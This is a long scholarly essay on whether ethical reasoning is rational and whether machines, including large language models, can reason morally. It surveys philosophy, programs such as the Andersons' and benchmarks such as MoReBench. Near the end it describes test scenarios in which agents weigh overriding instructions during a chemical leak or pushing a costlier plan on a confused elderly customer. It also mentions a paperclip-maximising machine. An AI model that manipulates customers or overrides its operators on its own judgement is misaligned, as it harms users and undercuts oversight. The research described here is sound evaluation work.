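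The same researchers later tested the effect of the video. All 730 students read and discussed an argument by James Rachels, and half also watched video from factory farms. Meat purchases fell again, but the video had no detectable effect on what students bought or believed. Disgust at the images is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, though social pressure during the discussions could.

Such a change can also last. In an experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues, students who heard one talk about how meat affects the climate and health bought less meat for three years. The talk presented facts rather than a philosophical argument, but facts about consequences are a large part of ordinary moral reasoning.

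On this evidence, reasoning can change people's judgements and behaviour, but it changes their judgements more. In the original class, the two groups differed by 14 percentage points in their opinion of factory farming and by 7 points in their purchases. Ethicists and professors outside philosophy differed by 41 points in their opinion of eating meat and by 8 points in whether they ate it at dinner. Giving up meat requires people to resist a habit several times a week, whereas they can change their opinion once, in a classroom, without giving anything up.

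### What philosophers and other cultures agree on

Reasoning might change people's judgements without bringing them closer together, and surveys provide some evidence about this. David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey collected the views of 1,785 philosophers around the world. Sixty-two per cent accepted or leaned towards *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts that hold independently of what anyone thinks, and 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Sixty-nine per cent favoured *cognitivism*, the view that moral judgements express beliefs that can be true or false, and 21 per cent rejected it.

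Emotivism and its successors are therefore minority views, but a majority of philosophers can be wrong. The sample was also not neutral, since fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, and people who think there is nothing to discover in ethics may be less likely to become philosophers. The figures also do not measure how many philosophers think moral judgements are answerable to reasons, because expressivists such as Simon Blackburn also give argument a place in ethics.

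Philosophers agree less about what morality requires. In the same survey, 56 per cent would not push the man off the footbridge and 22 per cent would. Respondents divided fairly evenly between theories based on consequences, duties and virtues. But about four in five thought early abortion permissible, and three in four opposed capital punishment. Philosophers can therefore agree on practical questions while supporting different theories.

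People across cultures widely agree about what is good in general. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues (2019) examined ethnographic records of sixty societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours, sharing fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases where the records included a moral evaluation, people approved of the behaviour. The exception was from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a display of courage. However, the study did not examine what people do when two praiseworthy things conflict. People who approve of both fairness and helping relatives may still disagree about whether an official should give his brother a job.

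Other studies have found deeper differences. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) asked more than 300 people in ten societies to judge acts such as taking someone's bag, deliberately or by mistake. Intent mattered a great deal in Los Angeles but much less on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry also describes a study of seven societies in which people judged harmful acts to be less bad when they happened long ago or far away. This result counts against the view that people everywhere regard moral rules as holding at all times and places.

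### Whether disagreement shows that ethics is irrational

Disagreement is often the first thing people mention when they deny that ethics is rational. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Thoughtful and well-informed people continue to disagree about moral questions.
2. If argument could support answers to those questions, such people would eventually agree.
3. So argument cannot support answers to them.

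The first step is true of many moral questions but not all, and the second is false of other fields. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, although matching coastlines and fossils already gave it some support. Physicists agree on the equations of quantum mechanics but still disagree about what kind of world they describe. When the journal *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 physicists in 2025, only 36 per cent supported the most popular interpretation.

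Geologists agreed on what kind of measurement would settle their dispute, and measurements of the sea floor eventually did. No measurement could settle whether to push the man. A sceptic can point to this important difference, but it also separates geology from a dispute about rational choice. In *Newcomb's problem*, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected you to take that box alone, and nothing if she expected you to take an open box with a thousand dollars as well. Some philosophers would take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always become rich. Others would take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box. In the PhilPapers survey, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one. No measurement could decide between the two sides, since they agree about all the facts,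 yet few people conclude that there are no better or worse arguments about how to choose rationally.

J. L. Mackie had a stronger argument, about what best *explains* moral disagreement. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. If people's moral views merely follow their way of life, the views are poor evidence of any independent moral truth. His explanation is plausible for many customs, and for the slave-owner who profits from believing that slavery is permissible. But not all opponents of slavery had a similar interest in what they believed, and some gave up money or risked their lives. The explanation also fits less well for people who reject their own society's customs, unless their criticism is just a product of some other part of their upbringing.

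Many moral disputes depend on different beliefs about the facts, but some may not. In the 1940s the philosopher Richard Brandt lived among the Hopi in Arizona, whose children sometimes caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds died. Brandt disapproved, and looked for a factual belief that would explain why Hopi adults did not. He found no sign that they thought birds feel no pain or are compensated in an afterlife. They seemed to agree with him about what happened to the birds but to care less about it. He may have missed a belief they did not mention, or they may never have thought carefully about the birds' pain. If neither is true, this was the kind of disagreement that Ayer thought no argument could settle. They could still have compared the birds with dogs or infants, but this might not have changed anyone's mind.

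## Arguments over whether a machine could reason ethically

A machine may not care about anything, and philosophers disagree about whether this prevents it from reasoning morally. If ethics is systematic reasoning about interests, nothing in its nature prevents a machine from doing it. For example, a tenants' committee deciding when a cellist may practise has to find out whom each option affects, state what counts for and against it, treat a pianist's request in the same way, and reconsider if it had the facts wrong. None of these steps obviously requires a human brain. But someone can reject the premise that ethics is reasoning of this kind, or accept it and doubt that a machine could finish the reasoning in time.

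### When people would accept a machine's judgement

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he found too unclear to discuss, with the question of whether people could tell a machine's conversation from a person's. Blay Whitby made a similar move in 2008 when he asked when, if ever, people would accept a machine's moral judgement. Programs already gave advice on patient care and entitlement to social benefits. Whitby argued that people would accept such judgements in some circumstances and that this creates urgent practical problems, but he did not claim that computers *ought* to make them. He also warned that computers seem free of prejudice but can in practice reproduce their designers' prejudices.

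In *On Computable Morality* (2011), Whitby separates the question of whether machines can give moral advice from whether they should. The two questions overlap because some ways of building an advisor may be better than others. For example, a program that follows written rules may be more predictable than one that uses other techniques.

Acceptance is a poor test of good reasoning, since people also accept bad advice from confident friends. Whitby noted that people seldom choose freely whose moral judgements to accept, because authority, social expectations and religion limit their choice. But a hospital can answer his question of whether to accept a machine's moral judgements without first settling what reasoning is, and it needs an answer before it buys such a program.

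### A program that learned from doctors' dilemmas

When duties conflict, Ross left the decision to each person's considered opinion. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson thought this unsatisfactory even for human beings, who may have no clear opinion or may favour whichever duty suits them. They wanted a computer to find a principle for deciding such conflicts, and chose a dilemma that many doctors face. When a competent adult refuses a treatment, the doctor must either accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind.

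Anderson and Anderson's *Machine Morality* scores each option on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. A score of +2 means the option strongly fulfils the duty, and −2 means it seriously violates it. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because his religion forbids medicines. He understands that the drug would probably prevent complications, though not severe ones.

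| | Respecting autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept the refusal** | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Try again** | −1 | +1 | +1 |

A patient's refusal is either fully autonomous or not. Accepting it may allow great harm, some harm or none, and may deprive the patient of a great benefit, some benefit or none. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 kinds of case. The Andersons took what they considered the correct answers from a discussion of similar cases by two bioethicists, and gave the computer the answers to four. From these the computer derived the principle that the doctor should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. The principle also matched the Andersons' answers in the other 14 cases.

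The man who refuses the antibiotic has decided autonomously, so the doctor should accept his decision. Adding up the scores would give the opposite answer, because accepting totals 0 and trying again to change his mind totals 1. If he had refused out of confusion, accepting would score only +1 for autonomy, and the same modest harm would be reason enough to try again.

The Andersons believe that nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in what ethicists already thought. Stating it is a real achievement, but a person has to make the most difficult judgement before the program starts. Someone must decide whether a patient's refusal of treatment is fully autonomous when his parents taught him from childhood that medicine is sinful. A doctor who thinks it is not will enter a different number from one who thinks it is, and will get different advice.

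The program also depends on the experts being right. The Andersons reply that machines should act only where ethicists agree, which is sensible, but experts can mostly agree and still be wrong. In the 1950s most American doctors thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and a program that learned from them would have learned to do the same.

One remedy is to keep testing what the program has learned. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues propose a version of reflective equilibrium in which researchers write moral principles as algorithms, compare the results with people's considered judgements, and revise. Suppose an algorithm gives donated kidneys to the patients in the best general health. Its designers may then find that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses, and change the principle. In this example, however, people notice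 the unfairness rather than the algorithm.

### Kant's test and Rawls's contract as designs

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to rely less on people's moral intuitions by turning Kant's universal-law test into a formal logic. It covers the false promise roughly as follows:

1. Karli's maxim is to promise Jan falsely that she will repay her, in order to get money for travel.
2. Replacing the names with variables turns this into a universal law: everyone who wants money for travel makes somebody a false promise.
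3. The logic also needs some facts. Someone else wants money for travel, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.
4. From the law and these facts, it follows that Karli's false promise would not get her the money.
5. But by acting on her maxim, she treats the false promise as a way to get the money.
6. She therefore wills a contradiction, and her maxim is impermissible.

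None of the supplied facts is moral, as Olson wanted. But the last, that people believe promises only when nobody lies, is much too strong, because people go on believing promises even though some are false. It also makes the universal law unnecessary for producing the contradiction. Karli's own lie is a false promise, so Jan will not believe her even if everyone else is honest. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and that a better version would need terms such as "few" and "most".

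This design has the advantage of judging an act together with its purpose, so it can forbid Karli to stab someone competing with her for a job but allow her, as a surgeon, to cut open a willing patient. But someone still has to choose how to describe the maxim, a difficulty Kant's human readers also face. Olson concedes that Karli's plan to murder her rival might pass if it were entered as a plan to destroy a collection of cells, and that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement.

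An earlier design, *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), adds Kant's rule to a logic of obligation inside Isabelle, a program that helps people construct and check proofs. Isabelle can list the facts that a proof uses, so someone who dislikes the conclusion can see which premises to dispute. Other researchers encoded Gewirth's argument from action to rights, and *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that automated provers helped reveal problems in it. A computer can thus help people criticise a moral argument even if nobody would let it make a moral decision.

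*Ethics for Robots* (Leben, 2019) starts from Rawls instead. Leben warns that machines trained on human judgements will pick up human biases, such as favouring relatives and ignoring people far away. He thinks morality evolved to solve the problem of how self-interested creatures can cooperate, and that engineers should tackle that problem rather than copy human judgements. He argues that the best solution is a contract like Rawls's, and that it leads to maximin, so a driverless car that cannot avoid hurting someone would choose the manoeuvre whose worst result is least bad. Given the figures that led Harsanyi's observer to let the cellist play until eleven, a machine like Leben's would stop her at half past nine.

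Leben compares solving moral problems to building bridges, where some designs are better than others whatever the local tradition. But engineers usually agree on what a bridge has to do. Even if morality evolved to make cooperation possible, that purpose does not single out maximin, because people can also cooperate under an even split, Nash's rule or Gauthier's. Leben also imagines Sartre's student replying "Great, thanks" when Sartre tells him he is free to choose. A programmer does have to be more specific than Sartre was, but a specific answer can still be wrong.

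### Whether moral judgement can be written down

Many philosophers doubt that any set of rules could replace good judgement. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone wrote rules to capture what a virtuous person knows, applying them mechanically would sometimes give an answer that seemed wrong to the person who wrote them. If he is right, a machine that only applies written rules will sometimes give wrong answers.

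A machine that learns from cases seems to escape this objection, just as a program can learn to recognise faces from photographs although nobody could write down how to do it. A critic may answer that the trained program still follows rules, since it runs on a computer. But these rules are an enormous number of arithmetical operations, which nobody could have drawn up as moral principles. A kind person's brain presumably also follows rules, the laws of physics, and this does not make her kindness mechanical.

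Learning from past cases has a different weakness, because those cases alone never determine how to treat a new one. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a program that predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. There are eight possible sequences. Whatever method the program uses, it will get all three days right in one sequence, two days right in three sequences, one day right in three sequences, and no days right in the remaining one. One method can do better than another only if some sequences are more likely than others.

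A program that learns from moral cases likewise needs an assumption about which similarities matter. Its builders supply one when they choose what to record, so they still have to make moral judgements. The Andersons recorded the harm to the patient but not, for example, whether he had young children. They planned to add features whenever ethicists gave different verdicts on two cases with the same scores, but someone who shares Dancy's doubts about listing every exception will suspect that they would never finish. The difficulty is not special to machines, because people also depend on assumptions they did not choose. If no case had any bearing on the next, as extreme particularism implies, people could not learn from experience either.

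### Sparrow's argument from moral authority

A machine might give good ethical advice and still be the wrong thing to consult. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man, Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give, follows that advice, and sleeps soundly.

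Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. Yet nobody would criticise Adam for using an app to calculate a mortgage, or for trusting a good mechanic about his car. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow explains that any competent person could do the calculation for Adam, but the decision about Zack is Adam's own. However good the advice was, any remorse he later feels will be for what he himself did.

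Sparrow adds that moral advice gets much of its weight from the person who gives it. Words that carry weight from a woman who once had to make this choice about her own father may be banal on a tea towel. A machine has not lived a life that could show whether it understands what is at stake, and it has no face or voice in which people could recognise sincerity. Sparrow concludes that a machine can be neither wise nor foolish.

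In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) replies with a different version of the story. Adam has long used an AI called Hal, which has recorded so much about him that it can predict most of his choices. He cannot make up his mind about Zack, time is running out, and he has considered tossing a coin. Hal knows Adam better than anyone else does, just as Adam knew Zack best. In this version, it seems reasonable for Adam to ask Hal, and he remains responsible for the decision.

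This shows less than it seems to, because Hal is only predicting which choice would fit Adam's values, and such a prediction could be accurate even if those values were terrible. Gogoshin's better reply is that someone might read the tea towel's message, think it over and decide to live by it without knowing who wrote it. If the app pointed out that Zack had spent his career defending the greatest good of the greatest number but had often put his own family first, Adam could confirm this from memory and decide how much it mattered, whatever the source. Sparrow accepts that books and machines can help people in this way, though he thinks such help often fails to move anyone. His argument is strongest where Adam would have to take the adviser's word, so it is a better reason not to treat machines as moral authorities than to deny that they can reason.

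### Whether moral agency needs feeling

Sparrow argues that a machine cannot act ethically because it cannot feel remorse, so its designers or users must answer for what it does. Others make the broader claim that nobody can understand morality without feeling. Someone who had never felt pain or pity might learn that people condemn cruelty but have no idea why.

The clinical evidence gives this some support, since the two people whose brains were injured in infancy never learned to reason about morality as adults do. But this evidence covers only humans. Gogoshin accepts that empathy may be the root of human moral knowledge but suggests that a machine might detect what matters morally in another way, just as bats find insects by sound and swallows find them by sight.

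This reply assumes that there are moral facts to detect. If Hume was right that the wrongness of a murder lies in the observer's disapproval, a machine without feelings can only predict what people would feel. It could still be useful, for example by pointing out that someone's anger would disappear if the culprit were his brother. But it would depend on people's feelings for its moral standards, much as a deaf piano tuner with an electronic meter depends on other people to decide what counts as in tune.

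### How hard moral theories are to compute

Even a machine that knew exactly what mattered might not be able to work out what to do. Stenseke explains why using the example of a salad bar with 30 ingredients. If each ingredient tasted the same whatever it came with, a customer could judge them one at a time. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may be delicious separately but horrible together, so to be sure of the best salad she has to consider every combination. There are 2³⁰ − 1 combinations, more than a billion, and considering one per second would take her about 34 years.

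Actions combine in the same way, since two medicines may each help a patient but together kill him. If a machine can perform any of *n* actions, it has 2ⁿ − 1 possible plans, and many more if the order matters. Four actions make 15 unordered plans and 64 ordered ones. Ten make 1,023 unordered plans and nearly ten million ordered ones. The machine also has to predict how good the results of each plan would be, which these figures leave out. Stenseke collects proofs that this is also very hard in general. For some kinds of planning with incomplete information and no time limit, no procedure can find the answer in every case.

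Rules can take less computation to apply. Stenseke considers a version of the Golden Rule that checks each action against everyone's preferences. For two actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people, this takes 80 billion steps, which a fast computer can do in seconds. But finding out what eight billion people want is difficult. Similarly, a robot can quickly obey a rule against harming people only after someone has worked out which of its actions would harm them.

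Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". His results concern the hardest cases of a problem, so they do not rule out a machine that chooses well among a few options. Settling for a good-enough plan is of limited help, because for several of these problems even an approximate answer is too hard to compute in general. Someone would also have to justify how far from the best is good enough, which is a moral question. Stenseke also assumes that designers can state moral problems precisely, and admits that his results may not reveal much about a particular driverless car.

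People would find the same calculations at least as difficult, and nobody blames a doctor for not comparing a billion treatment plans. The results therefore count less against machines than against theories that require anyone to find the best plan every time. Stenseke suggests that a theory meant to guide people should not give them problems they cannot solve. Utilitarians can answer that their theory states what makes an act right and leaves people free to use simpler rules to make decisions. In his thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), Stenseke recommends designing each machine around the human practice in which it will work.

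### Reasoning about ethics and caring about it

Gogoshin observes that people usually find it harder to do the right thing than to know it, because they are impulsive, selfish or weak-willed. Machines may not have these failings, but a machine that works out the right answer will not necessarily act on it. The Andersons used their principle in a system that reminds patients to take their medicine and decides when to report a refusal. The system follows the principle because they built it to. A fraudster could use the system's scores to find patients who are easy to persuade.

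The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this separation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He wrote "almost" partly because a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than any human and aim only to make as many paperclips as possible.

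A strong form of moral rationalism would contradict this:

1. Anyone who reasons well enough recognises what morality requires.
2. Anyone who recognises this is moved to do it, unless he is irrational.
3. A sufficiently intelligent machine would reason well enough and would not be irrational.
4. So it would come to have moral aims, whatever goal its builders gave it.

If this argument is sound, no machine above a certain level of intelligence could devote itself to making paperclips at everyone else's expense. Bostrom can accept the first two steps and deny the third, because a machine might be excellent at choosing means and still lack whatever else full rationality involves. A Kantian could then call the machine irrational, but it would be no worse at achieving its goals. So the claim that morality is rationally required contradicts the orthogonality thesis only when combined with the claim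 that great intelligence brings full rationality and the motives that go with it.

The claim that morality is rationally *permitted* is compatible with the thesis. On Gert's view, other people's interests can justify a sacrifice, but someone who disregards them need not be irrational. A machine that cares for patients and one that ignores them may therefore reason equally well. Whether moral judgements are answerable to reasons does not matter here either, because a machine could know which judgements the best arguments support and be indifferent to them, just as an atheist can be an expert on canon law.

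Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Training a machine on human writing may well give it some human concerns along with knowledge. But if reason permits morality without requiring it, the machine's developers cannot infer from its intelligence that it has those concerns. They would have to find out what its goals are as well as how well it argues.

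## Tests of moral reasoning in language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will argue about ethics on request, so researchers can now measure how well a machine does it. The models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and developers then train them further on ratings of their answers. Given the case of the cellist and the driver, such a model will list both neighbours' interests, suggest a practice mute and probably propose a timetable. It is much harder to find out whether the listed interests influenced the timetable.

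### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral *performance* from moral *competence* in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a paper in *Nature*. A model shows performance if it gives morally acceptable answers, and competence if it gives them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. A model might tell the cellist to stop at half past nine only because advice columns about noisy neighbours usually end in a compromise. Haas and her colleagues call this the *facsimile problem*: a model may imitate moral reasoning without any real understanding.

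Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, which try to make an imitation of moral reasoning break down, alongside tests that look for positive evidence of competence. A teacher can similarly change the diagram to find out whether a student understands a proof or has only memorised it. Haas and colleagues mention two further difficulties, that moral decisions depend on many considerations whose importance changes with the context, and that people around the world who use the same model disagree about morality.

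The distinction matters most when a model is used on cases that nobody tested. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham gives the example of allocating organs for transplant and quotes the paper's claim that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". This is reasonable, although good answers to many varied new cases would also be evidence of reliability. People would not always pass a strict test of competence either, since some keep a moral judgment after giving up every reason they offered for it.

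Most existing tests do not address the problem. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, argues that researchers have mainly checked whether models match human judgements. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* adds that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so support different conclusions about the same kind of model.

### MoReBench

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to grade models' moral reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. They collected 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, the model itself must act, for example as a research agent that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

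For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote a *rubric*, a list of at least 20 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, and a second expert reviewed it. The experts weighted each of the 23,018 criteria from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically damaging). A response that meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one scores 100, and one that does the opposite scores 0.

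There were too many criteria to grade by hand, so another language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, checked whether each response met each one. In its worst category, it scored about 76 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with a human grader. GPT-5 was a slightly better grader but cost about 80 times as much.

The main results concern the models' *thinking traces*, the text they produce before their final answer. The table lists some of the 14 models and the percentage of criteria each satisfied.

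| Model | Identifying considerations | Weighing them logically | Avoiding harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 55.9 | 51.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 26.9 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 65.1 | 83.9 |
| **Average of all 14** | **52.7** | **47.9** | **81.1** |

In their discussion, Chiu and colleagues give the average score for logical weighing as 41.5 per cent, but the scores for the 14 models average 47.9 per cent. By either figure, the models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at explaining how competing considerations relate to each other. In a case about chess coaching, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to identify that students who rely too much on an AI tutor may play worse in their next tournament.

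A model's skill at mathematics or programming did not predict its score, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same company. The researchers suspect that smaller models have to write out more of their steps, which gives the judge more to credit. If so, the test partly measures how much of its reasoning a model writes out. For GPT-5 and other commercial models, the judge usually saw only a summary of the reasoning trace, and even a full trace may not show what produced the answer.

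In a further 150 scenarios, the models had to reason within a particular moral theory. They averaged 65.9 on Kant's theory and 64.8 on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58.0 on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 on Gauthier's theory of bargaining. Scores varied widely between models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scoring 27.3 on Gauthier and Qwen3-235B scoring 72.2. The researchers suggest that Kant and Bentham may be more common in academic writing, in which case a high score on either would reflect familiarity as much as skill.

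To check the rubrics, experts wrote their own reasoning for 30 of the dilemmas, in about 500 words each. The judge gave an average of 0.53 out of 1 to those aiming for high quality and 0.55 to others who argued for the opposite conclusions, so the rubrics don't favour one verdict over another. But even trained philosophers doing their best missed much of what a colleague had listed in the rubric, so a model's score of 50 or 60 is weak evidence that it reasons badly.

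### Zhu and Lazar's reanalysis

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark compares two different tasks. The philosophers had to list everything that might matter, whereas the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too. For 100 dilemmas, GPT-OSS-120B then judged how much of the human rubric each model's rubric captured.

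| Model | Score for the model's ordinary analysis | Human rubric captured by the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The first three are large commercial models, and the other four are small enough to run on a good home computer. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant moral considerations. That may be true, but LLaMA 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro here, so the task does little to show what distinguishes the stronger models. Longer lists are also more likely to match something. In another sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, while the human rubrics had about 23. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is different from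 organising them into a sound argument.

Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, they also found 5,748 criteria that only a model had listed and 2,542 that only the human had, even though they had chosen dilemmas where the human rubrics seemed most distinctive. However, nearly two thirds of the difference comes from criteria about practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting concrete steps. For harms, benefits and other consequences, the numbers of criteria that only one side listed were almost equal.

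In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. The human rubric included two points missing from GPT-5.4's: another journalist might write the article anyway, and the rest of the band may be blameless. It left out three points that GPT-5.4's included: the investigation was unfinished, the journalist's love of the band could bias him, and he should consult an editor. These points are sensible, but the advice to consult an editor would apply to almost any newsroom dilemma.

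Zhu and Lazar then examined the human rubrics. Under the benchmark's instructions, experts were to write criteria that most good responses would meet, without tying them to one line of argument. But one expert required a response to explain that refusing medication "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward". GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 human criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and proposed a new version of any that broke the instructions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposals. This process changed 44 per cent of the criteria. Under the revised criterion about the therapist, a response must address the practical implications of declining medication.

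After the rewriting, the average score of 13 models rose 18.4 points, from 70.9 to 89.3. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, DeepSeek R1 and V3.2 Exp, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2 Pro, Qwen 3.5 in two sizes, and Gemma 3 4B. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, 20.8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least, 16.8.

Some of the original criteria were clearly too narrow, and Zhu and Lazar are right that a model should not lose marks for missing one expert's favourite argument. But a more general criterion is almost always easier to meet. The tiny Gemma 3 4B scored higher on the rewritten test (89.0) than Claude Sonnet 4 (84.2), so the test may now be so easy that it cannot distinguish good reasoning from adequate reasoning.

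The figure of 44 per cent also depends on who applies the rule. When three models checked the same sample, GPT-5.4 rejected 48 per cent of the human criteria and Kimi K2.5 only 30 per cent. All three rejected the same 24 per cent. All three also rated the human criteria as less general than the models' own, but models may be biased towards the way models write. Nobody asked a fresh group of philosophers to decide which criteria were too specific.

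RIET Lab reached a similar conclusion after testing how twelve frontier models applied a moral principle to a situation in a small benchmark. Follow-up experiments suggested that the output format and the framing of the task caused a large share of the low scores. These findings and the experts' modest scores on *MoReBench* make it hard to defend the claim that current models cannot identify what matters in a clearly described dilemma.

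### Moral language and moral choices

Models may also score well because they have learned how thoughtful moral writing sounds. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested this with Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages justify their choices by appealing to punishment and self-interest, those at the middle stages to social expectations and rules, and those at the highest to abstract principles such as human rights.

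The researchers gave six dilemmas, including Heinz's theft of the drug, to 13 models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B, Ministral 8B, and four versions of Qwen3. Other language models assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses. They placed 86 per cent of the responses at the two highest stages, where Kasat and her colleagues expect only about 20 per cent of human answers. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, had an average stage of 5.17. Asking a model to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

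Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suspect that training rewards answers that invoke dignity and rights, so models learn to talk that way whether or not those ideas affect their choices. They acknowledge that the study is weakened because Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to say, and the judges had similar training. They also find it suspicious that each model stayed at roughly the same stage whatever the dilemma. But a human philosopher who appealed to principles in all six dilemmas would do the same, even if her arguments had little else in common.

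A gap between a model's reasons and its choices would be more damaging. For most models, the two broadly agreed. The gaps were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, where high-stage reasons accompanied choices that the judges associated with lower stages, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 model. However, Kohlberg ranked people's explanations, not their decisions, because someone can defend either answer to Heinz's dilemma at any stage. An answer that cites human dignity and concludes that Heinz should not steal may therefore be poorly argued without being contradictory.

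### Changes that should not matter

A better way to expose an imitation is to change a morally irrelevant detail and see whether the verdict changes too. Zhu and Lazar cite two studies that found such effects, but do not say which models the researchers tested. In 2026 Andrew Shaw and colleagues reported that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that language models amplify human cognitive biases in moral decisions. The order and wording of cases also influence moral philosophers, and Cheung's result suggests that replacing a person with a model could make this problem worse.

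In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) varied the labels in prompts about dilemmas for driverless cars and found that very subtle changes could alter the moral preferences that older models appeared to have. One of the models, LLaMA2-7B, also had trouble following the instructions, so some of its failures were not failures of moral judgement.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, turned this idea into a systematic test. They don't assume that any particular answer to a dilemma is right. They ask only whether a model follows a coherent policy, and they divide this into four conditions:

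1. *Stability*: rewording a situation without changing any moral feature should not change what the model does.
2. *Monotonicity*: as the stakes rise, the model may switch from one choice to the other, but it should not switch back and forth.
3. *Decisiveness*: the model should not act like a coin toss when it meets the same situation repeatedly.
4. *Pareto viability*: when everyone affected prefers one option and everyone in authority permits it, the model should choose it.

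Each of the four conditions gets a score, with 1 as the best. Decisiveness, for example, is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of runs in which the model takes an action. This is 0 if the model acts half the time, 0.64 if it acts nine times in ten, and 1 if it always or never acts. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a model that scores 0 on any condition gets 0 overall.

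The researchers placed nine models in three simulated jobs. In the first, a monitoring agent sees a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. In the second, a support agent could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost. In the third, a customer of a financial company asks an agent what the company does with her data, but the agent has instructions to send her a link rather than answer. Each situation came in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and each model made 10,500 decisions.

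No model did well in all three jobs. Most strikingly, rewording a situation at one level of seriousness changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by 99 percentage points. The largest change for GPT-5.4 was 97 points, and for eight of the nine models it was more than 50.

These are the worst cases from many comparisons, and three scripted situations are a small sample. Llama 3.3 scored a perfect 1.00 on the chemical leak but 0.36 on the financial company. Several models were almost perfectly coherent in at least one job, so Libert and colleagues go too far when they suggest from the inconsistent results that language-model agents are not yet the kind of thing that can follow human values at all. The evidence does justify distrusting any report based on a single wording.

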